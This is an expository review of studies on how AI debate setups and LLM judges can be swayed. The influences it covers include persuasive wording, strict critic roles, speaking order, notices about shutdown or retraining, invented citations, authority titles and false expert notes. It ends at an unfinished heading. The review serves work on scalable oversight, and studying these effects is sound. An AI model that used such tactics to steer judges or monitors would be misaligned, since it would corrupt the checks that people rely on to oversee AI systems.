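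If the judge is equally confident in every verdict, the two rates are the same. Suppose it gets three of ten questions wrong, with a confidence of 0.8 on those three and 0.5 on the rest. The POR is 30%, but the CW-POR is $2.4/5.9$, or about 41%. A CW-POR above the POR means the judge is, on average, more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

The five judges were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Agarwal and Khanna plot their results as curves rather than listing the rates. Most of the judges had their lowest CW-POR at limits of about 90 to 120 words. Beyond that, the rate for Mistral 7B climbed again, and the rates for Llama 3.2 and Granite 3.2 8B were also higher at 300 words. Phi-4 14B's rate stayed comparatively low, but the model remained fairly confident in its wrong verdicts. Llama and Qwen 14B became less confident in their wrong verdicts as the texts grew longer.

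TruthfulQA marks some questions as adversarial, meaning they were written to trick models. Agarwal and Khanna expected these to produce the most overrides, but only Mistral and Qwen had higher override rates on them, and the differences were slight. The other three models did worse on the ordinary questions.

Persuasion may not have caused all the errors counted in these rates. TruthfulQA's false answers are common misconceptions, so a small model might choose one even if nobody argued for it. The design also always pairs the false answer with the forceful style. To isolate the effect of style, the judge would have to read both answers in neutral form as well, and the persuasive agent would have to defend the truth in half the runs. The experiment does show that a small judge can choose the false answer even when the transcript explains the true one.

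### Arguing against one's own belief

An advocate assigned the wrong answer may believe it, and then it can argue as sincerely as its opponent does for the truth. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a debater's belief in its position affects how well it does.

Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They defined a model's belief as the position it gives when asked the same question several times and again in different words. They started with 300 questions and dropped those on which any model changed its position after rewording, which left 145. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each pair of models argued both sides of every question.

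The results include Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the probability that debater 1 wins is

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for the position they believed.

The debaters' skill also affected who won. Although each model argued both sides, o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash when the two wrote their arguments simultaneously. If a pipeline assigns the wrong answer to o3 and the right one to Gemini, it badly violates the assumption that the debaters are comparably skilled.

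Carro and colleagues then asked GPT-5-chat to compare individual arguments by the same model, one for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though positions that matched the model's belief had won more debates.

Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one rejects may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments. Another possible explanation is that the LLM judge already agreed with the debaters. In simultaneous debates, an average of about 85% of its verdicts on each question favored the same position, regardless of who argued for it. For example, one question is whether a courtroom judge should accept a bribe to acquit a guilty defendant. If the debaters and the LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, all reject bribery, the case against the bribe will tend to win even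 when it is less well written. Debaters arguing for what they believe would then win more often because the judge shares their view, and their belief itself would have no effect.

Both explanations are a problem for assigning sides at random. With two different models, random assignment balances skill over many debates, because the stronger model argues for right and wrong answers about equally often. But it doesn't correct for the stronger model being assigned the wrong answer in a single debate. When Khan and colleagues compared debaters, they dealt with this by running each match twice, with the sides swapped, and averaging the results.

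When both advocates are copies of the same model, assigning sides at random doesn't cancel out the effect of belief. If the model believes that Answer 1 is better, the copy assigned Answer 1 always argues for what it believes, and the other copy always argues against it. Any advantage from belief therefore always goes to Answer 1. This helps the judge if the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the debate favors the same wrong answer the model would have chosen alone.

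Letting the agents choose their sides creates a different bias. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's belief, all four models became much more likely to choose the side the judge would prefer. Without a description of the judge, they rarely chose a side that contradicted their beliefs.

### Letting agents concede

Agents can instead start on opposite sides and be allowed to change their minds. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used difficult questions on which two models gave different answers, at least one of them right. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its first answer. In the other condition, the models looked for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed premise or a single step of reasoning, and either could adopt the other's answer after each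 turn. A weaker model then judged the result, with an average accuracy of 62.1% when the models could concede and 49.2% after a standard debate.

The theory in the paper shows when conceding should help. Let $P_{\text{right}}$ be the probability that the agents agree on the right answer, $P_{\text{split}}$ the probability that they never agree, and $q$ the judge's accuracy when it has to choose between two answers. If the judge accepts any answer the agents agree on, then approximately

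$$\text{accuracy with concession} = P_{\text{right}} + q\,P_{\text{split}}, \qquad \text{accuracy with fixed sides} = q$$

Suppose the judge picks the right answer 55% of the time when the agents disagree, whether they were assigned fixed sides or allowed to concede. If agents who can concede agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 20% and stay split in 30%, overall accuracy is 66.5%. If they agree on the right answer in only 30% of cases and the wrong one in 40%, accuracy falls to 46.5%, below the 55% with fixed sides. Under this assumption, allowing concession helps whenever the agents' agreed answers are right more often than the judge would be.

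Fixed sides therefore help most when the judge is good or the agents tend to converge on the same mistakes. They ensure that an agent argues for the right answer until the end, whereas agents that can concede may abandon it before the judge sees the case. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the agents follow their instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that a dishonest model could exploit either format.

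### When a critic helped a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a format in which neither agent has an assigned position. A proposer writes a solution and defends it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides for itself whether the solution is correct and argues for that conclusion. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so the experimenters could check every solution automatically.

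They scored the judges with macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of relevant cases it catches. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and it penalizes judges that accept every solution. If 70% of solutions are correct, such a judge has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

The table shows the change in macro-F1 from open consultancy to debate, in percentage points. The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

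| Debater | Judge | Task | Change | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

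Debate improved the verdicts in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, though it remained significant. In the first three pairings, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points, while the rate at which they rejected correct ones stayed about the same.

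Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. The debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, including the two that failed, so this alone isn't enough. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read.

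In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure. In the success, the proposer's program had to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. It rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n-1$. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave a case that would fail, $n=3$ and $s=3$, which is impossible because the smallest sum is 5. The judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

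In the case where the judge failed, a program gave the wrong result for $n=0$, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for $n=0$ that the program did not contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether a judge that checks carefully would benefit from a critic no better than itself, or how a judge that doesn't check would fare with a much better critic. A judge that doesn't check might improve simply by copying the better critic's verdict.

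Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The judges did just as well when they saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent review.

These results support adding a critic, but they don't show that the critic should be assigned a position. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, so the judge could learn something from whether it objected. A con agent must object whether the answer is right or wrong, so the judge can learn something only by checking what it says.

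## How roles, wording and order tilt the debate

A debate can be unbalanced even when each side has its own agent, because someone still decides how strict each agent should be, how often the agents reply to each other, which agent speaks first and what the judge reads besides the answers. Any of these choices could change the verdict on the stress tips, even if both lists stay the same.

### One strict agent and one lenient one

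In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether pairing a strict agent with a lenient one cancels out their leanings. They used 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries from SummEval, all with human scores on a 5-point scale. The six judge models were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3.5. In the main runs, the same model played both agents.

The agents first score the text separately. For essays, the strict agent is told to assume that the text is flawed and to give at most 3 on any criterion without specific evidence of quality. The lenient agent has to give at least 3 unless a flaw is obvious. In each of four rounds, the agents then read each other's scores and reasons and may revise their own. The final grade is the average of their last scores.

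To find out which part of the setup mattered, Song and colleagues also tested a single judge, each role alone, a pair of neutral agents, and a strict and lenient pair that could read each other's reasons but not each other's scores. The table gives averages over the six models. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical distance from the human score, with large misses counting more, so lower is better. Spearman's correlation measures only how well the ranking of the texts matches the human ranking.

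| Setup | Essays: mean | RMSE | Spearman | Summaries: mean | RMSE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | – | 4.29 | – | – |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Lenient agent alone | 3.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 4.23 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Strict agent alone | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Two neutral agents | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 3.96 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
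| Strict and lenient | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 3.83 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Strict and lenient, numbers hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 3.67 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The strict role caused the drop in scores. On its own, it lowered the average essay score by 0.61 compared with the single judge, and adding a lenient partner restored only 0.17 of that. The neutral pair went through the same number of rounds, and its average score stayed within 0.1 of the single judge's.

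Essays scored 2.90 after the debate, below the midpoint of about 3.15 between the strict and lenient results. Summaries scored 3.83, also below their midpoint of 3.95. The lenient agent therefore conceded more than the strict one.

The revision prompts may have contributed to this. In the essay task, the strict agent is allowed to raise a score it set too low, but the lenient agent must lower any score it gave without evidence. The summary prompts word the two requests alike, and the extra drop in that task was about half as large. But the two tasks also differ in language and subject, so this comparison is only suggestive.

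Song and colleagues report that the lenient role had about a tenth of the strict role's effect. They measured both effects against human scores, but the single judge already scored lower than humans did. Compared with the single judge, the lenient role raised summary scores by 0.29 and the strict role lowered them by 0.26, so the strict role had a clearly larger effect only on essays. The single judge's prompt for summaries also asked for a "strict and consistent evaluator", which may have lowered its scores.

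A uniform drop in scores matters when a text has to reach a pass mark, but not when a pipeline only ranks answers scored the same way. But the debate also ranked the texts less accurately, and the strict role doesn't fully explain this. On essays, about two-thirds of the loss in correlation appeared with the neutral pair, so most of it may come from the exchange itself. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' devil's advocate improved the ranking of summaries, in a system that left the critic's own score out of the grade.

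Hiding the scores tested for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number one has just seen. If anchoring had caused the error, hiding the scores should have reduced it. Instead, the agents' scores ended further apart, and their average was further from the human scores.

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini's mean essay score fell from 3.08 to 2.45 over the rounds, while Gemma 3 27B stayed close to the human mean. The two Qwen3.5 9B agents started a point apart and nearly agreed after one exchange, but on a score that was far too low. The error also depended on which model had the strict role. The RMSE on essays was 1.14 with Qwen3.5 9B as the strict agent and Gemma 3 27B as the lenient one, and 0.75 with the roles swapped.

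### A critic that is asked to disagree

An agent can also tilt a debate without preferring high or low scores. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the judge a critic whose instructions encouraged it to disagree. The judge scores two answers, the critic attacks that verdict and offers its own, and the judge then keeps or revises its verdict. The debate runs for three rounds in total, and the judge's last verdict counts.

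Ma and colleagues tested nine pairings of judge and critic, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B. The 919 pairs of answers came from MT-Bench and a set based on human preferences. Each debate ran with the original prompt and again with one change for every agent:

- **Position:** the two answers swap places.
- **Verbosity:** the second answer becomes longer.
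- **Bandwagon:** a line claims that most people prefer one of the answers.
- **Chain of thought:** the judge works through the task itself before it looks at the answers.

The consistency rate is one minus the flip rate. The table shows how it differed, in percentage points, from a single judge's consistency rate. Each figure is the midpoint of a published confidence interval. The last column covers the meta-judge, a different design that rules on verdicts several judges reached independently.

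| Bias | After one round of debate | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Verbosity | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Bandwagon | −4.4 | −2.6 |
| Chain of thought | −11.1 | −2.0 |

Consistency fell by an average of 8.3 points in the first round (95% interval 6.6 to 10.0) and then stayed about level, apart from a recovery of roughly half a point for bandwagon bias in round three. Larger models were affected too. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on MT-Bench, its consistency when positions were swapped fell from 82.1% to 71.5%. The size of the drop also depended heavily on the critic. With R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B as the judge, the same measure fell by 1.8 points against Llama and by 17.8 against DeepSeek-V3.

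Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but a lower consistency rate could also mean that debate makes verdicts more random. Both are bad in a judge, but only bias gives someone a way to steer its verdicts. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict in both conditions for 80% of pairs, and a critic then reverses its verdict in a random 10% of all runs. Consistency falls to about 69%, even though the critic doesn't favor the first answer, the longer one or the popular one. A no-cue baseline and a verdict shift rate would help to distinguish bias from randomness.

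The meta-judge, which either picks one of the judges' verdicts or writes its own after reading them, did much better. Its consistency was on average only 1.4 points below a single judge's. The loss was small but significant with verdicts from two judges, and there was no significant difference overall with three or four. When the meta-judge wrote its own verdict after reading four others, its consistency under a swap of positions was about 2.7 points higher than a single judge's. In their introduction, Ma and colleagues favor having the meta-judge write a verdict over having it pick one, but they found no significant difference between the two when they tested them (p = 0.076).

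Reading other models' verdicts therefore seems less of a problem than arguing with a critic that has to find fault. But the two designs also combine different numbers of models, so the instruction to disagree may not explain the whole gap. Debate also doesn't always reduce consistency from round to round. Consistency rose slightly when the critic used PINE, a method for removing position bias.

More rounds of debate didn't undo the harm in either experiment. In Song and colleagues' debates about essays, the error generally grew after the first exchange, as some models' scores kept falling.

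### Rhetoric that adds no facts

Even when both sides have equal roles and a fixed number of turns, one side can use wording that exploits the judge's biases. An October 2026 study by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories in which one agent accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both agents had the same story and were told not to invent evidence. Each described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal.

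Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal in one of four ways: adding technical-sounding jargon, using logical fallacies such as the false dilemma, lengthening the text with an extra supporting reason, or rearranging earlier information to exploit anchoring. They applied each rewrite to the culprit's side in some debates and to the innocent suspect's side in others, so a judge that favored the rewritten side could not simply be favoring the truth.

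**Human judges** shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) in a study where 369 participants each judged one debate. This figure is half the verdict shift rate as defined earlier. The first speaker won 67% of the time when the rewrite was on its side and 50% when it was on the opponent's, a difference of 17 points. The estimates for the four kinds of rewrite ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant by itself.

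People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it less often than the other participants (48% against 63%). Recognizing the tactic may have made them less susceptible to it, but they were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so some may have named a side they had already rejected for other reasons.

The study used LLM judges to screen the rewritten debates. Six models judged each debate in advance, and Liu and colleagues kept a rewrite only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. We can't tell from those shifts how often such rhetoric sways an LLM judge, because debates that didn't sway any model were rewritten again. The human result also applies only to rewrites that had already swayed at least one model.

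The other side had little chance to defend itself, because Liu and colleagues left its speeches unchanged and its rebuttal still answered the original argument. An opponent that had read the new version could have pointed out the false dilemma or asked what the jargon meant. The experiment is a good test of whether people notice such tactics without an opponent's help, but a weaker test of whether the tactics work in a live debate.

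### Speaking first and speaking last

The same participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may not reflect an advantage to speaking first, because each of the four stories was run in only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two of them, and those two may just have been easier. Running every story in both orders would be a cleaner test.

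Speaking last seems to help agents. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B) debate questions on common sense, ethics and general knowledge. In one set of runs, one copy had read a false passage relevant to the question. It wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and no agent was warned that the passage might be false.

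When the misinformed agent spoke last, the others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and task. They adopted it less often when that agent spoke earlier. These figures describe the agents' own answers, not the verdict of a judge reading their debate.

The misinformed agent had more influence than an uninformed one mainly because it dissented more often. After the first turn, it disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. When a peer disagreed with the misinformed agent, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than to adopt the answer of a dissenting uninformed agent. False information can therefore spread through a debate without the forceful style that Agarwal and Khanna gave their false answers.

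The rule for ending a debate can give the last speaker even more power. Becker and colleagues tested a rule they call consensus, in which the system takes the last speaker's answer at the final turn. The speaking order stays the same, so the same agent always speaks last. They also tested a vote, which doesn't give the last speaker this power.

When one agent in three had read the false passage, discussion was no more accurate than a majority vote of three independent answers. On the ethics questions, it was 7 to 12 points less accurate under voting, because the misinformed agent persuaded peers who would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or all three agents were misinformed, discussion often improved accuracy, by up to 24 points under voting.

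None of this shows how speaking order affects an LLM judge. D3's judge, for instance, doesn't have to join the discussion or adopt a speaker's answer. A test of speaking order would give the judge the same opening arguments in both orders while keeping the order of the answers fixed.

### Whether the judge sees the discussion

Most judges in a debate pipeline read the discussion along with the answer. This makes the effect of the discussion hard to measure, because the discussion may change both the answer and how the judge rates it. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated these two effects in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*.

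An agent first answered a question alone, then read the views of six simulated people and answered again. The six all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong one, or split evenly. In half of these trials, one of the six also had a title such as "team leader". A judge then rated the agent's second answer from 1 to 5 twice, once without seeing the six views (blind) and once with them (informed). The questions came from three benchmarks, 500 from each.

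Peers' views changed the answers, as expected. On TruthfulQA, Guerra and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer supported the chosen false claim. This probability averaged 14.2% without peers, 9.0% after six correct peers and 32.6% after six wrong ones.

They then estimated each judge's reaction with a statistical model of its ratings. For judge $j$ and an answer of quality $\theta$, the underlying score is

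$$\mu = \alpha_j(\theta - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d$$

where $\alpha_j$ is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones and $\beta_j$ is its severity. The last term applies only to informed ratings. In it, $d$ is 1 if the peers were all correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if they were all wrong. A positive $\gamma_j$ means that the judge rates the same answer higher when it sees correct peers and lower when it sees wrong ones.

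On TruthfulQA, $\gamma_j$, which is measured in log-odds, was 0.637 for Mistral-7B, so showing it six correct peers multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.9. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini had negative values, meaning they rated an answer lower beside correct peers and higher beside wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted, at −0.008, although its value was positive on the other two benchmarks.

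Suppose a developer wants to measure how much wrong peers damage an agent's answers. If Mistral reads the discussion before rating the answers, the damage will look larger than if it rates them without the discussion. If GPT-4o reads the discussion first, the damage will look smaller. Averaging the two judges' ratings could hide the discussion's effect, even though it distorts both sets.

A negative value doesn't show that a judge resists peer pressure, because the statistical model records whether the peers were right but not whether the rated answer agreed with them. GPT-4o might rate an answer higher for disagreeing with six wrong peers, or it might rate a wrong answer higher for agreeing with them. These two effects would need separate estimates.

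Hiding the discussion removes one influence on the judge, but blind ratings can still be wrong when the judge can't tell whether an answer is right. The four open models agreed only weakly even when they didn't see their peers' views, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). They rated known correct answers 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% when they also had the correct answer to check against.

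In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), adding completely irrelevant information barely changed the average performance of most safety judges, while relevant context consistently helped on one of the two datasets. Performance was measured by F1 score, which, like accuracy, can hide changed verdicts that cancel out. Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern for single agents answering questions. Irrelevant passages usually lowered their accuracy by at most 6 points, while relevant but false ones lowered it by 12 to 43. Extra text seems to do the most harm when it is relevant to the question, as arguments in a debate are supposed to be.

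### Telling the judge what its verdict will cause

The judge's prompt can also state the consequences of a verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) to label answers as safe or unsafe, without any debate. Each judge saw the same 1,520 answers under four system prompts. One prompt was neutral. The other three each added a notice of one consequence for a model: retraining for low scores, permanent shutdown for low scores, or release to millions of users for high scores.

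All three notices tended to make judges more lenient. Gupta and colleagues had expected this of the first two, but had expected the third to make judges stricter. The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks came from DeepSeek-R1 on subtly harmful answers, where the share labeled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The paper's tables show that this shift came from the notice about release to millions of users, although the abstract links it to retraining and shutdown.

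The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across the two safety benchmarks, but averaging the results in their detailed tables gives only 0.3 to 2.6. They also count 58 of 72 combinations of judge, notice, benchmark and answer type as lenient, including those with no change. In the tables, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 didn't change. The imbalance is still clear, but the 72 combinations aren't independent tests because they reuse the same answers and baselines.

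Leniency sometimes reduced errors. On HarmBench, one of the safety benchmarks, Qwen wrongly labeled 10.0% of the safe answers as unsafe with the neutral prompt and 7.3% with each of the notices. But the same leniency also led it to label more of the subtly harmful answers as safe.

It is also unclear whether the judges reacted to the consequences. Each notice began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT", and opposite consequences moved the verdicts in the same direction, so any official-looking notice might have had this effect. A placebo notice, such as one giving the date of the evaluation, would help settle the question. DeepSeek-R1 also ran at temperature 0.6 with one judgment per answer and condition, so some of its individual shifts may be random.

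A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in any of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 reasoning traces from the runs with notices. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the bias does not show in the judge's visible reasoning. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which I would expect to appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content. The count of zero could therefore be due to a faulty search, and someone would need to read a sample of the traces to rule that out.

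## Invented oracles and experts

The notices in Gupta and colleagues' experiment described what would happen after the verdict. A notice can also claim that someone trustworthy has already reached a verdict. A false claim of this kind is fabricated authority. A judge that ignored every claim about an expert's verdict would also make mistakes, because a reliable expert's opinion is evidence.

### Four forms of authority

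In the stress example, an invented authority could support Answer 2 in four ways:

- **A source cited inside the answer.** Answer 2 could credit its advice on muscle relaxation to a textbook that doesn't exist. Ye and colleagues tested invented citations in 2024, and Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test on newer judges.
- **A title given to an agent.** The system could call the agent arguing for Answer 2 "Expert" and leave the rest of its instructions alone. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, tested nine such titles.
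- **An outside verdict reported to the judge.** A line in the prompt could claim that a psychologist had reviewed both lists and preferred Answer 2. Brown and colleagues tested a false note of this kind.
- **An oracle.** The line could instead claim that a source that knows the right answer had picked Answer 2. Nobody appears to have tested an invented oracle in a pipeline with pro and con agents.

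Marioriyad and colleagues attached expert labels to answers. These labels are a different kind of cue because they indicate who wrote an answer, not that anyone has checked it.

Software testers also use "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of that field, argues that an oracle is only as trustworthy as its source, meaning whatever someone would cite to defend the verdict. An invented authority has no such source. The review's argument is conceptual rather than a measured result, but it applies to all four forms.

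### Citations that don't exist

Ye and colleagues had another model write a fake book reference, web address or quotation for the worse of two answers. They measured how often each judge then kept its original verdict, and how often it did so when they only repeated the original prompt. The last column in the table is the difference between these two rates, which removes most of the verdict changes that would have happened anyway.

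| Judge | Same verdict on repeat | Same verdict with fake citation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

The comparison is approximate because the citation test used only 150 of the dataset's 439 pairs. Web addresses changed fewer verdicts than books or quotations did. In their case studies, Ye and colleagues found a judge openly favoring answers because they had citations.

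These percentages don't show which way the verdicts moved. A judge biased against citations would also change some verdicts, and because the fake citation was always attached to the worse answer, that bias would look like good judgment.

Lukassen and colleagues therefore put the citations on the better answer as well. They tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option without writing any text. The typed models' median accuracy was 66% with no citation, 81% with an invented citation on the worse answer, and 41% with one on the better answer, so these models tended to choose against the cited answer.

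The five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were also biased when the invented citation was attached to the better answer. Invented citations therefore still change verdicts, but adding one to help an answer may now hurt it.

It isn't clear that these judges are making a mistake. Some of the invented references were implausible, and a careful human reader might also mark down an answer for citing a book that doesn't seem to exist. Neither study tested real citations, so the results don't show whether the judges mark down only fake citations or citations in general.

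### Agents with impressive titles

Choi and colleagues used ChatEval, the system in which agents discuss two texts without assigned sides. One agent had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles. The titles came from a theory in social psychology that distinguishes different sources of power:

- **Legitimate power** comes from a formal position (judge, foreman, management).
- **Referent power** comes from personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor).
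- **Expert power** comes from knowledge (specialist, expert, attorney).

The General Public agent spoke first, and the two then alternated for 12 turns. Only the role name in the agents' instructions varied. Choi and colleagues recorded which text the titled agent preferred after its first turn, then checked how often the General Public agent agreed with that choice at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12. They used 140 pairs of texts with no definite right answer, so that the agents wouldn't agree just because one text was correct.

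The table shows how much agreement rose between turns 1 and 4, in percentage points. Each figure is an average for three titles, calculated from Choi and colleagues' published results for each.

| Type of title | GPT-4o, FairEval | GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | DeepSeek R1, FairEval | DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | +1.6 | +10.0 | +10.4 | +10.6 |
| Referent | +8.4 | +18.3 | +11.7 | +9.4 |
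| Expert | +7.9 | +14.4 | +10.4 | +8.3 |

Agreement changed little after turn 4. Choi and colleagues conclude that expert and referent titles have more influence than legitimate ones. The GPT-4o results fit that conclusion, but the DeepSeek R1 results hardly differ among the three types. However, DeepSeek R1's agreement with expert titles reached 100% on Topical-Chat, so it could not have risen further.

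Rising agreement alone doesn't show that titles matter, because two agents with no titles might also converge as they talk. Choi and colleagues ran a second experiment that kept the conversation identical and changed only the role labels. Overall, they concluded that the agents ended up closer to the titled agent's view because the titled agents kept to their positions while the General Public agents were more flexible, not because the General Public agents actively deferred to authority.

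*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests a similar process in ChatEval discussions generally, in which an argument that appears early and is repeated becomes the anchor for the whole discussion. This can happen without any agent having an expert title, as with the convincing errors that Kumar and colleagues found spreading in ChatEval.

The titled agent's influence also depended on whether it preferred one text. Between turns 1 and 4, the General Public agent's agreement with it rose by about 29 to 36 points when it had a preference, but fell by more than 30 points when it scored the two texts equally. GPT-4o gave equal scores in 12% to 45% of cases when it played the titled agent, depending on the title and dataset.

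Choi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a neutral authority has no influence. But the pattern could also appear if GPT-4o gives fewer ties as a discussion goes on. The General Public agent would then move away from a partner that had called a tie and towards one that had made a choice, whatever the partner's title.

An advocate in D3 always meets both conditions, since it has to take a side and keep defending it. Giving one advocate a title could therefore matter more there than in an open discussion. But the agent that changed its position in Choi and colleagues' experiment was a participant, whereas D3's judge only reads the arguments.

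### An expert's verdict in the prompt

Brown and colleagues' judges had less reason to rely on what they were told, because each could inspect another AI agent's work with tools, for example by running code, querying a database or opening files. The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They checked five sets of tasks covering databases, file systems, web research, software repair and work in a computer terminal.

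In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, rated the run 0.99 and passed it. Brown and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, claiming that a domain expert had already screened the run and found that it failed some requirements. The judge again confirmed all 200 rows but rated the run 0.70 and failed it.

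The false note overturned some correct verdicts for every judge on every set of tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overturned an average of 18% of correct verdicts across all five sets, compared with 40% in the worst case. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

Brown and colleagues changed parts of the note one at a time to learn which ones mattered, using only Sonnet 4.6. The judge received a failed run and a list of seven or nine possible errors, and marked the ones it found. They measured the note's effect as the number of additional errors the judge marked with the note, divided by the number it had left unmarked without it. For example, if the judge marked 2 of 9 errors without the note and 5 with it, the effect was 3 out of 7, or 43%.

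- **Assertion:** telling the judge that an error was present had a much larger effect than asking it to check for the error.
- **Source:** a domain expert had the most influence and an earlier LLM judge the least, although every source had a substantial effect when the note asserted something.
- **Confidence:** the effect grew steadily as the wording went from "might" to "definitely".

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length. Mentioning an expert was therefore not enough to change the judge's findings.

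On four of the five sets of tasks, notes falsely claiming failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes falsely claiming success. The exception was software repair, where the record of the agent's work often included tests that the work had passed. Notes had roughly twice the effect when they appeared in the system prompt or in a user message at the end as when they appeared in the middle of that record. An advocate's claim about an expert appears inside a debate transcript, so it may have less influence than the same claim in the judge's instructions.

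### Finding the right answer and then giving it up

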